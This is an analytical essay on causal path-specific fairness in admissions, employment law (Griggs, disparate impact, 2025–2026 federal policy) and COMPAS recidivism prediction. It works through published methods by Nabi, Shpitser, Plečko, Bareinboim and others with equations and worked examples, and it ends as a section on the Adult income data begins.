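The majority still allowed colleges to consider an applicant's discussion of how race affected their life, "be it through discrimination, inspiration, or otherwise". A benefit for someone who overcame discrimination must be tied to that person's courage and determination. Roberts added that colleges may not use essays to recreate the system the Court had just struck down.

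This could mean that race may affect admission indirectly, or that colleges may reward only a different trait, courage. On a causal graph, both descriptions fit the same path:

$$\text{race} \to \text{experience of racism} \to \text{courage} \to \text{admission}$$

The majority's condition concerns the last arrow, from courage to admission. Applicants who show equal courage should presumably get equal credit, whether they faced racial hardship or a serious illness. Courage is then what Kilbertus and colleagues call a resolving variable, and race may affect admission only through it. If the college gives extra credit because the hardship was racial, race also affects admission directly.

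Sotomayor thought this left colleges little, and called the passage an attempt to "put lipstick on a pig". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting in the UNC case, compared two applicants, one from a white family that had attended the university for generations and one from a Black family that segregation had once kept out. She argued that a college cannot understand the second applicant's history fairly if it must disregard race. The majority would let the college read about that history but reward only what the history shows about the applicant as an individual.

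Checking whether a college complies would be hard. An essay about racism is evidence of courage, but it also reveals the writer's race. Race can therefore have an influence through the essay along both the permitted path and the barred one, so the two effects are not identifiable. Switching the race on the application form would not help, because the essay would contradict the form.

### Enrolment and lawsuits since the ruling

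Harvard has reported these shares of its entering classes, among students who disclosed their race:

| Entering in | Black | Hispanic | Asian American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, the last class before the ruling took effect | 18% | 14% | 37% |
| 2024 | 14% | 16% | 37% |
| 2025 | 11.5% | 11% | 41% |

The Black share fell by more than a third in two years, though less than forecast at trial. Results at other colleges varied widely. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the Black share fell from about 13% in recent years to 5% in 2024, while the Asian American share rose from 41% to 47%. At Yale that year, the Black share stayed at 14% and the Asian American share fell from 30% to 24%. These figures don't show whether a college obeyed the ruling, because the mix of applicants, recruiting, financial aid and students' willingness to state their race can also change.

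More recent lawsuits have challenged the use of proxies, criteria that do not mention race but are related to it. Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, dropped its entrance test in 2020, reserved places for the best students at each middle school, and gave credit for experiences such as growing up poor. The Asian American share of its offers fell from 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court upheld the plan, partly because Asian Americans still received a larger share of offers than their share of applications, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2024. Justice Samuel Alito objected that this reasoning allows deliberate discrimination as long as the group it harms still does well. The Court also declined to hear a challenge to a Boston plan that allotted places at selective schools by zip code.

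Path-specific fairness fits these cases poorly because it concerns whether race may affect admission through neighbourhood or poverty, while the courts also consider why the school adopted the criterion. A rejected applicant generally has to prove intent, unlike an employee, who can challenge a job requirement for its unequal effects alone. If two schools had identical rules and causal graphs, but only one had chosen its rule to change its racial mix, only that school would be at legal risk.

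The Trump administration takes a broad view of proxies for race. In July 2025, the Justice Department warned in guidance that asking applicants about "lived experience" or obstacles they have overcome can be unlawful if the purpose is to favour a racial group. The guidance is not binding, but it makes it riskier for colleges to use the essays that the Supreme Court allowed.

The administration has also demanded admissions data. Columbia and Brown agreed in July 2025 settlements to hand over figures by race, grades and test scores, and the following month President Trump ordered the Education Department to collect similar figures from colleges nationwide. In February 2026, the Justice Department sued Harvard to obtain applicant records. Seventeen states challenged the Education Department's survey, and in April a federal judge blocked it for their public universities, finding that the government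 had rushed it.

Figures on race, grades and scores can show that a college admits one group less often than another with the same academic record, but not whether the cause was race itself or something in the essays and letters. Card and Arcidiacono could not settle that question even with far more detailed data.

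## Griggs v. Duke Power: job-related requirements as permitted paths

The Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power* lets American workers challenge a job requirement for its unequal effects alone. The case concerned a power station in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. The facts here come from the Court's opinion, as published by FindLaw.

Until 1965, Duke Power employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other four departments. When it dropped that policy, it began requiring a high-school diploma from anyone who wanted to leave the Labor Department. From 2 July 1965, the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act banned discrimination in employment, new recruits to the other departments also had to pass two aptitude tests. The company later let existing workers without a diploma transfer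 if they passed two tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical understanding. The pass mark was close to the median for high-school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had finished high school. In another case, 58% of white people and 6% of Black people passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used for existing workers.

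The lower courts found that Duke Power had not meant to discriminate, and let the requirements stand. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the company. Chief Justice Warren Burger traced the unequal results to segregated schools and wrote that Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". An employer could keep such a practice only by showing that it was related to job performance. Duke Power had never studied whether its requirements met that standard. A vice president testified that the company adopted them because it thought they would improve the workforce. White workers hired without diplomas before the diploma requirement were doing their jobs satisfactorily and winning promotion about as often as graduates.

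On a causal graph, the dispute looks like this:

$$\text{race} \to \text{schooling} \to \text{diploma} \to \text{transfer}, \qquad \text{diploma} \overset{?}{\to} \text{job performance}$$

Whether the law permits the path on the left depends on the arrow on the right, which is not part of that path.

### How far the legal terms match the paths

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that falls more heavily on one group. Business necessity is the legal defence that a practice with unequal effects is justified because the job or business requires it. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, by the computer scientists Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim, translates these terms into causal paths. The ban on disparate treatment bars the direct path, the ban on disparate impact bars indirect paths, and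 business necessity makes exceptions for some of them.

This translation is useful but inexact because, as in the admissions cases, the law considers intent and a causal graph leaves it out. If the courts had found that Duke Power adopted the diploma rule to keep Black workers out, the rule would have been disparate treatment, even though the graph has no direct arrow from race to transfer. An employer's intentions can also make it unlawful to remove an indirect effect. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. Formulas that use race to cancel a bias, such as the insurer's $3X - 6A$, carry a similar legal risk.

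The law also assigns burdens of proof. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department, sets out the three steps that Congress wrote into the statute in 1991:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
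3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Two years earlier, in a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, the Supreme Court had left workers with the burden of proving that a practice was unjustified. The same graph and data could therefore have led to opposite verdicts in 1990 and 1992 if neither side could prove whether the practice was justified. In Kilbertus and colleagues' terms, Congress moved the law from the benevolent viewpoint to the sceptic's.

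The third step compares practices, so it can't be represented with a graph of a single practice. Suppose two tests predict performance equally well, and 60% of white applicants pass each. If 30% of Black applicants pass the first test and 45% pass the second, an employer who refuses to switch to the second can lose, even though the first is job-related.

Finally, a worker can establish disparate impact without showing that race caused the disparity. If a firm requires ten years' experience, the rule will exclude more members of a racial group that happens to be younger, which is a disparate impact under the law. Path-specific fairness does not count this disparity, because race does not cause age and so no causal path runs from race to the decision.

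European Union law makes a similar distinction. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The employer can objectively justify the rule by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim through appropriate and necessary means. Because the means must be necessary, the employer's defence has to address less harmful alternatives, whereas in the United States the worker has to raise them. A genuine occupational requirement is almost the only defence to direct racial discrimination. The worker does not have to prove intent for either kind of discrimination. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, also by Plečko and Bareinboim, notes that the European Court of Justice has in some rulings accepted a large enough loss of accuracy as a justification.

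### Splitting a disparity into three parts

Plečko and Bareinboim include differences like the one in age by dividing the gap between two groups into direct, indirect and "spurious" parts. A spurious difference is real, but the trait does not cause it. It comes from background variables, $Z$, that are related to the trait without being affected by it. With $a$ for the disadvantaged group, $a'$ for the other and $M$ for the mediators, the gap in a prediction $\hat{Y}$ is

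$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[\hat{Y} \mid a'] - \mathbb{E}[\hat{Y} \mid a] ={}& \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\hat{Y}(a', M(a)) \mid a] - \mathbb{E}[\hat{Y}(a) \mid a]}_{\text{direct}} \\
&+ \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\hat{Y}(a') \mid a] - \mathbb{E}[\hat{Y}(a', M(a)) \mid a]}_{\text{indirect}} \\
&+ \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\hat{Y}(a') \mid a'] - \mathbb{E}[\hat{Y}(a') \mid a]}_{\text{spurious}}
\end{aligned}
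$$

In the first two lines, the race of members of the disadvantaged group is changed, first along the direct path and then along the other paths. The third line compares these members, with their race changed along all paths, to the actual members of the other group.

Suppose a firm predicts applicants' job performance from a test $M$, years of experience $Z$ and race, with $A = 1$ for the disadvantaged group. Its score and the applicants' actual average performance follow these invented equations:

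$$\hat{Y} = 0.5M + 0.5Z - 2A, \qquad Y = 0.2M + 0.5Z$$

Race lowers the disadvantaged group's test results by 10 points. The group also has four fewer years of experience, but only because its members are younger. The table's last three columns show the gaps that Plečko and Bareinboim's rule would require, depending on what counts as a business necessity.

| Part of the gap | Firm's score | Actual performance | Nothing necessary | Test necessary | Test and experience necessary |
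|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Indirect, through the test | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Spurious, through experience | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

A permitted part must be the same size in the score as in actual performance, so the firm's score fails even if the test is necessary, because it gives the test two and a half times the weight it should. This rule is closer to *Griggs* than the original form of path-specific fairness, which places no limit on a permitted path. The evidence at Duke Power suggested that a diploma made little difference to performance. If so, the permitted effect would have been close to zero, and calling the diploma necessary would not have saved the diploma requirement.

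The "nothing necessary" column satisfies demographic parity, since the average score is the same in both groups. Predictive parity instead requires people with the same prediction to have the same average results whatever their group. The two criteria conflict whenever the groups' actual results differ, as they do here by 4 points. Plečko and Bareinboim place them at opposite ends of one scale. As more paths count as necessary, the permitted gap approaches the real one, and the best prediction from all the recorded facts satisfies predictive parity.

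This shows what someone must believe about the paths to prefer one criterion to the other, but the two criteria cannot both hold. The upper end of the scale is also less exact than the lower end. Adding random noise to the best prediction would leave all three averages unchanged, but equal scores would no longer mean equal performance, for the same reason that a noisy admissions test overrates the lower-scoring group.

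The rule also depends on how performance is measured. If $Y$ is a supervisor's rating and supervisors mark down Black workers, their bias becomes part of the measured performance gap, and the rule can permit it. Researchers can also disagree about how to classify a variable. Plečko and Bareinboim use zip code as an example of a background variable that the trait does not affect, while Zhang and colleagues put it on a path from race to the loan decision. An analyst who permits spurious differences but bars indirect ones would allow redlining under the first classification and forbid it under the second.

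### The price of barring a path

A lender or employer who pleads business necessity is in effect claiming that the business would suffer without the path. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* measures one version of that loss. The path-specific excess loss is the accuracy given up when one path is barred:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\hat{Y}^{S \cup \{p\}}, Y)] - \mathbb{E}[L(\hat{Y}^{S}, Y)]$$

$L$ measures error, and $\hat{Y}^{S}$ is the most accurate predictor for which the protected trait's effect is zero along the paths in $S$ and matches the real effect along the others. The formula gives the extra error from adding path $p$ to those already barred. This extra error can depend on the order in which paths are barred, so Plečko and Bareinboim average it over every possible order. They also count the spurious part as a path.

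They tried the method on public data about credit-card customers, with gender as the protected trait, default as the outcome and age as the background variable. The mediators were education, marital status, employment and financial history. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random customer who paid.

| Part removed | Accuracy lost | Reduction in the gap between men and women |
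|---|---|---|
| Direct | Indistinguishable from zero | Indistinguishable from zero |
| Indirect | About 5% of AUROC | About 1.5% |
| Spurious | Indistinguishable from zero | Indistinguishable from zero |

In the accompanying story, an imaginary bank keeps the indirect path because the mediators reflect customers' spending behaviour. That is a reasonable defence of using financial history but a poor defence of using marital status, and the calculation combines the two. An appendix explains how to split the indirect effect by mediator. A real bank would need to do this before claiming that each mediator was necessary.

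Barring paths can also discard more information than necessary. In a linear example in the same paper, barring the direct and indirect paths forces the model to drop the mediator entirely, including differences between people that are unrelated to the trait. Subtracting the trait's contribution, as the insurer's formula does, would keep that information, but the method rules this out because the subtraction is itself a direct effect of the trait.

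A court could use the excess loss as evidence in the second or third step of a disparate-impact case. If barring a path does not make predictions worse, it is hard to call the path necessary. A 5% drop in AUROC would not settle the matter by itself, because the law doesn't say how much accuracy a business must give up. The calculation also compares models built from the same records, so it would not reveal a better test that the employer has never tried.

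### The law in December 2026

*Griggs* is still law, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). That December, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers federally funded programmes. It did not invite public comment, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. The law firm Ogletree Deakins lists similar 2026 rules from the departments of the Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor.

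For employers, the most important document is the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026, written for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. It finds the agency's guidelines unconstitutional because they push employers to make race-based decisions to avoid lawsuits. The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. A practice would need only to be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and SAT scores would be presumed job-related. The worker would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative existed.

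This reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, which held that good intentions do not justify a requirement unrelated to the job. Duke Power's vice president gave a rational purpose for the diploma rule, so the rule might well pass the new test. The 1991 statute also requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related, which seems inconsistent with presuming that it is.

The opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling or a statute, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green in *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Workers can still bring their own claims under Title VII and state law. But under the EEOC's enforcement plan, quoted in AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*, the agency will not start or continue disparate-impact litigation. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported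 that the agency had sent the White House a plan to withdraw its 1978 guidelines on selection procedures, which tell employers how to show that a test with unequal results is job-related. According to Ogletree Deakins, the published timetable put final action in November 2026 and the effective date in January 2027.

In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a dispute about middle-school admissions in Maryland. The case concerns whether a group that claims to be the target of a race-neutral policy must show disproportionate harm (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the ruling could also affect employment law.

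Some states have moved the other way. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring and other job decisions. It also forbids them to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected trait, which in effect bars the causal path that runs through zip code.

Hiring and lending software usually leaves out race, so any effect of race is likely to be indirect and unintended. Federal agencies have now stopped pursuing effects of this kind. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues that an AI screener should still be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. She warns that such tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. A rejected applicant who sues alone has to identify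 the practice that caused the disparity, usually without access to the model or to other applicants' results.

Lenders also face less federal pressure since the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Private plaintiffs can still sue in some cases, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows claims based on unequal effects. A company that stops checking for such effects could therefore still lose a lawsuit. Adjusting a model to reduce a racial gap is also risky, because the Office of Legal Counsel regards neutral changes made to alter racial balance as intentional discrimination.

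### Making the paths part of an audit

In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (September 2026), Kareem and Çeliktaş propose that institutions routinely produce evidence about paths. The proposal is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those used for credit and hiring. Before using a model, an institution would publish a causal graph with each path marked as admissible or inadmissible. A signed record of every decision would identify the version of the graph in force, and a tamper-evident log would let an auditor check that nobody had later altered the record.

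The main measure is the Causal Harm Rate, the share of people whose decision flips when the trait changes along the barred paths only. Kareem and Çeliktaş tested it mostly on 10,000 synthetic loan applicants, whose overall characteristics they matched to figures from the Palestine Monetary Authority. The table shows the results for four versions of the lending process.

| Bias built into the data | Men approved | Women approved | Causal Harm Rate |
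|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 25.5% | 0.012 |
| Gender acts only through permitted variables | 32.1% | 25.5% | 0.000 |
| Direct penalty for women | 45.0% | 16.3% | 0.430 |
| Penalty for applicants over 55, as a proxy for gender | 30.6% | 20.9% | 0.386 |

The second and third rows show the appeal of the measure, which is unaffected by a gap that comes only from permitted variables but responds strongly to a direct penalty. The fourth row is a problem because, in the equations that Kareem and Çeliktaş publish, age does not depend on gender, so changing an applicant's gender cannot alter the decision through age. The rate along that path should be zero, so the 0.386 must come from something other than the effect the measure is supposed to isolate.

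The measure also depends on an accurate graph. When Kareem and Çeliktaş omitted the direct arrow from gender to the decision, the rate in the third row fell from 0.430 to 0.012, below their compliance threshold of 0.05. They recommend careful modelling and expert review. But an institution that knows it has a problem has an incentive to omit the arrow, and a signature proves only that the institution used the graph it published.

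Committing to a graph in advance still helps, because it prevents a lender from waiting for a complaint and then deciding that zip code was a legitimate factor. The proposal would be stronger if a regulator or independent auditor drew the graph and marked the paths, and if the record included evidence that each permitted variable predicts repayment or job performance. Without that evidence, Duke Power could have marked its diploma requirement as admissible and reported a Causal Harm Rate of zero.

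## COMPAS: limiting the effect of race on predicted reoffending

Much of the argument about COMPAS, a risk score sold by the company Northpointe, depends on whether race should be allowed to affect a prediction through the defendant's criminal record. Because the record helps to predict new arrests, a court will find it harder to ignore than an employer would find a diploma requirement that predicts nothing. But the record may also reflect how closely the police were watching.

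The public data come from Broward County, Florida, which used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores that defendants received in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later arrests. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black people and 23% of white people as medium or high risk. Northpointe defended the score on other measures. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, for example, similar shares were arrested again, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants. Both patterns can occur together because the groups' overall rearrest rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants by ProPublica's counts.

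Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the ProPublica file most researchers use has 998 too many reoffenders, because ProPublica kept people it could not follow for two years only if they were rearrested. Removing the extra reoffenders lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2% but hardly changes the error rates that started the dispute.

### The path that Nabi and Shpitser barred

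Nabi and Shpitser used the Broward data to build a new predictor of reoffending for Black and white defendants. In their graph, race $A$ affects rearrest $Y$ directly and through prior convictions $M$:

$$A \to Y, \qquad A \to M \to Y$$

Age and sex, $C$, also affect convictions and rearrest. Nabi and Shpitser barred the direct path and allowed the path through convictions. They allowed the second path "for illustration" and did not argue for doing so.

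The direct path here runs from race to rearrest, which is something that happens to the defendant rather than a decision by a court. It therefore covers every way race affects rearrest other than through past convictions, including through poverty and police attention. A predictor trained on these data will learn that effect, and barring the path is meant to keep it out of the predictions given to the judge.

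### Fitting the model

The method has three steps.

1. Write the barred effect as a formula in the observed data. With $a$ for white and $a'$ for Black, the chance of rearrest for white defendants, if race changed along the direct path only, is

$$P(Y(a', M(a)){=}1) = \sum_{c,m} P(Y{=}1 \mid a', m, c)\,P(m \mid a, c)\,P(c)$$

The effect is the odds of this divided by the odds with $a$ in both places. A ratio of 1 means no effect. The formula relies on the same assumption about hidden factors as the Berkeley calculation.

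2. Choose a narrow band around "no effect". Nabi and Shpitser allowed ratios from 0.95 to 1.05.

3. Find the model that fits the data best among those that stay inside the band:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \arg\max_{\alpha}\ \mathcal{L}(\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0.95 \le g(\alpha) \le 1.05$$

$\mathcal{L}(\alpha)$ is the likelihood, the probability that a model with settings $\alpha$ assigns to the data, and $g(\alpha)$ is the estimated barred effect. For COMPAS, Nabi and Shpitser used a variant of this step. Their model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. They drew versions of it at random and discarded any whose estimated barred effect fell outside the band.

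Without the constraint, the ratio was 1.3, so a white defendant with a 40% chance of rearrest would have had a 46% chance if race had changed along the direct path. With the ratio inside the band, the same change would leave the chance between 39% and 41%.

Nabi and Shpitser think of the constrained model as describing a "fair world". The model approximates the probability distribution closest to the real one among those in which the barred effect is small enough. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is roughly how poorly one distribution matches another. The fair world is a statistical construction, not a description of Florida without racism. For example, the model need not lower Black defendants' risk to the level of white defendants. It may lower Black defendants' risk part of the way and also raise white defendants' risk, if that fits the data better.

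The constraint reduced accuracy only slightly, from 67.8% of test cases predicted correctly to 66.4%. A model that left out race altogether scored 64.0%. Always predicting "no" would be right about 53% of the time, since that share of the Black and white defendants in ProPublica's file were not rearrested. Somewhat surprisingly, the model without race did worse than the one that had to keep race's direct effect near zero. A flexible model can still use race where its effect varies between records, as long as the average effect stays in the band. Nabi and Shpitser gave no margins of error, however, so some of the difference may be chance.

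They also tried to judge Northpointe's own score. They didn't have its formula, so they approximated it from convictions, age and sex, and estimated a direct effect of 2.1, which they called severely discriminatory. That figure calls for caution because a formula that uses only those three inputs has no direct path from race. The real COMPAS also draws on family history and social status, which the public file lacks, and any influence of race through those factors would appear as a direct effect in this graph.

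### Defendants from the unfair world

A fair model has to make predictions about people in the real world, where race has effects that the fair world does not allow. A guarantee that holds in the fair world may therefore not hold for a new defendant with five convictions, and no one can tell how many convictions that person would have had in the fair world.

Nabi and Shpitser predict from only the facts whose distribution is the same in the real and fair worlds, and average over the rest. If $W$ stands for these facts, the prediction is $\mathbb{E}^*[Y \mid W]$, the expected outcome in the fair world for people with those facts.

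Suppose fitting the model has altered the distribution of convictions. In the fair world, 70% of white men aged 25 have few convictions and a 30% risk of rearrest, and the other 30% have many convictions and a 60% risk. The method then gives every white man aged 25 a risk of $0.7 \times 30 + 0.3 \times 60 = 39\%$, regardless of his record, even though the path through convictions was supposed to be permitted. Nabi and Shpitser accept that they are "selectively ignoring some known information" and consider this unavoidable.

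How much information the method ignores depends on which formula is used to estimate the effect. The method averages over the variables whose models the constraint has changed, and different formulas for the same effect involve different models. For COMPAS, Nabi and Shpitser chose a formula that needs no model of convictions, and they treated race as if it were randomly assigned. Under their own rule, they could then use each defendant's record, which probably helps explain why accuracy fell so little.

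### Two repairs

Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, avoid the averaging by fitting the model to old and new cases together and treating the new defendants' outcomes as missing data. This requires refitting the model whenever a new defendant arrives.

They also prove that letting the constraint alter more of the distribution produces a fair world at least as close to the real one, because there are more ways to satisfy the constraint. They therefore built "hybrid" versions that also adjust how common each set of background characteristics is, by giving people unequal weights. A second theorem shows that when the barred paths include the direct one, the model can be rewritten so that a single coefficient represents the whole barred effect. Ordinary software can then set that coefficient to zero.

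They tested these ideas on 5,000 simulated cases, a fifth of them with missing outcomes:

| Method | Direct effect remaining | Prediction error (mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.19 | 0.999 |
| 2018 method | 0.05 | 3.497 |
| Barred effect as one coefficient | 0.00 | 3.377 |
| Hybrid | 0.02 | 1.166 |
| Hybrid, with one coefficient | 0.00 | 1.569 |

Unlike the hybrids, the second and third methods average over the mediator, so almost all of the lost accuracy came from the averaging and very little from enforcing fairness. However, Nabi and colleagues measured the remaining effect in the fair world, where the hybrids have also changed the mix of people. A court would want to know the effect among its actual defendants.

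*Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, by Razieh Nabi and David Benkeser, deals with this more directly. It leaves the population as it is and looks for the most accurate predictor whose barred effect in that population is zero. The general theory comes from Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models*, who show that for many constraints the best fair predictor is the ordinary predictor plus a correction that one can write down. For path-specific effects and squared error, the correction is

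$$\hat{Y}^*(z) = \hat{Y}(z) - \theta\,\frac{G(z)}{\mathbb{E}[G(Z)^2]}$$

Here $z$ is a person's full record, $\theta$ is the barred effect as a difference in risk, and $G(z)$ measures how strongly a change in that person's prediction would change the effect. If only the direct path is barred, $G$ is $-1/P(a \mid c)$ for white defendants. For Black defendants it is

$$G = \frac{1}{P(a' \mid c)} \cdot \frac{P(m \mid a, c)}{P(m \mid a', c)}$$

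which is largest for those whose records are more typical of white defendants.

In an invented example, half the defendants of one age and sex are Black and half are white. White defendants with few convictions have a 30% risk, and those with many have a 60% risk. Being Black adds 6 percentage points at either level, so $\theta = 0.06$. Seventy per cent of the white defendants and 50% of the Black defendants have few convictions. $G$ is then −2 for white defendants, 2.8 for Black defendants with few convictions and 1.2 for those with many, and its mean square is 4.32. The correction averages zero across all defendants, adding 2.8 points to every white defendant's risk and subtracting 3.9 points from Black defendants with few convictions and 1.7 from those with many.

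Each person's record still counts, but Nabi and Benkeser warn that the corrections will burden some groups more than others. They suggest that in some settings the constraint should hold within narrower groups. The formula also uses race openly, which carries legal risk. But because the condition applies to an average, it does not force the lottery that the model college faced.

Nabi and Benkeser also work out when the correction succeeds in practice. In their 2024 simulations, when the outcome model was wrong, estimating the barred effect by a method that does not rely on that model clearly failed to remove the effect. Such an estimate measured the effect in the real outcomes, but the correction must cancel the effect in the faulty predictor. This result goes against Nabi and Shpitser's 2018 advice, which recommended such methods in case the outcome model is wrong. Estimates that used the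 faulty predictor brought the effect close to zero in large samples, though the predictions were less accurate than they could have been. Neither repair has been tried here on the Broward data, so the evidence for both comes from mathematics and simulations.

### Barring the path through convictions

In the invented example, Black defendants' average risk is 51% and white defendants' is 39%. Half of this 12-point gap comes from the direct path and half from convictions. If both paths are barred, the formula adds 6 points for every white defendant and subtracts 6 for every Black one:

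| Defendant | Ordinary prediction | Direct path barred | Both paths barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, few convictions | 30% | 32.8% | 36% |
| White, many convictions | 60% | 62.8% | 66% |
| Black, few convictions | 36% | 32.1% | 30% |
| Black, many convictions | 66% | 64.3% | 60% |

Convictions still strongly affect a defendant's score within each group, but a white defendant now gets a score 6 points higher than a Black defendant with the same record. People will see this as a correction if they think the police inflated Black defendants' records, and as discrimination if they think the records are accurate.

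*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* comes closest to a test on the real data. Plečko and Bareinboim compared non-white with white defendants and treated juvenile record, prior offences and the current charge together as mediators. The table gives each part's contribution to the gap in percentage points, with 95% margins. A positive number means a higher rate for non-white defendants.

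| Part of the gap | Actual rearrest | Northpointe's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 ± 2.6 | 6.0 ± 3.0 |
| Indirect, through record and charge | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 7.7 ± 1.5 |
| Spurious, through age and sex | 3.2 ± 1.5 | 3.8 ± 1.6 |

If only the direct path from race is barred, a predictor that matched actual rearrests would need almost no correction, while Northpointe's predictions contain a barred effect of 6 points. If the paths through record and charge are barred too, the effect to be removed would be about 5 points for the first predictor and nearly 14 for Northpointe's. Plečko and Bareinboim built predictors for the different choices of which paths to bar. Barring more paths brought the groups' average predictions closer together but made the predictions less accurate and less well matched to each group's real rearrest rate.

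Plečko and Bareinboim's direct effect on rearrest is close to zero, whereas Nabi and Shpitser's ratio of 1.3 amounts to about 6 points. The comparison groups differ, since "non-white" includes Hispanic defendants. Plečko and Bareinboim also included more mediators, so some of the effect that looked direct in 2018 may run through juvenile records and charges. The spurious part is another reason for caution about the 2018 figure, because it suggests that race is related to age and sex among these defendants and so can't be treated as if it were randomly assigned.

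Other papers analyze the same data differently. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) estimates the racial bias in the dataset at 12% to 19%, depending on which of three causal methods it uses. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) calculates bounds instead of single estimates and finds evidence of racial bias through a spurious path. Path-specific fairness would not count this bias.

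### What a criminal record measures

Researchers disagree about what the variable is. Nabi and Shpitser call it prior convictions, Plečko and Bareinboim call it prior offences, and *Fair and Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Policy Learning* (2023) describes a count of prior arrests in the same dataset. The difference matters because an arrest requires only a police officer's suspicion, while a conviction also requires a plea or a verdict.

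Ideally, the graph would split the path in two:

$$A \to \text{conduct} \to M \to Y, \qquad A \to \text{policing} \to M \to Y$$

Most people who permit the use of criminal records presumably mean to allow the path through conduct and would bar the path through policing. The Broward file measures neither conduct nor policing, so it can't be used to separate the two paths.

There is little outside evidence in this debate. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) states that racial profiling influences prior arrests, but does not measure by how much. ProPublica cites a 2013 study in which Canadian researchers examined another risk score. They found racial gaps more consistently in the United States than in Canada, and suggested that bias in the justice system might distort measured reoffending. ProPublica also cites a 2016 study of about 34,000 federal offenders. Black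 offenders had higher average risk scores, but the researchers concluded that bias was not the reason.

Checking whether past records predict future arrests equally well for both groups doesn't settle the matter, because records and arrests both depend on how often the police catch people. Suppose two men each commit ten offences, and the police catch one man 10% of the time and the other 30%. On average, the first will have one arrest on his record and the second three. If each then commits four more offences, the first has a 34% chance of at least one new arrest and the second a 76% chance. Their records predict rearrest well even though the two men behaved identically.

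In *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2018) call this kind of problem retrospective bias, meaning that the historical data already reflect discriminatory practices. Their method extends the constraints from predictions to decisions, such as whom to detain. Better evidence on policing would have to come from outside the arrest records. Researchers could compare crimes that victims report with offences that police find by searching people, or ask people anonymously what they have done. Without such evidence, permitting the whole path through convictions means assuming that unequal policing contributed nothing worth correcting, which is a strong assumption when the score may help keep someone in jail.

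## The Adult income data: correcting predictions for individuals

Nabi and Shpitser's method averages over parts of a person's record, so it can give the same prediction to people with very different records. In the 2019 version of *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa instead corrects the record by estimating what it would contain without the barred influence, then predicts from the corrected record. The main test uses the Adult dataset, a 1994 US census extract common in fairness research. It covers 48,842 people, and the task is to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year (over $100,000 in 2026 money).

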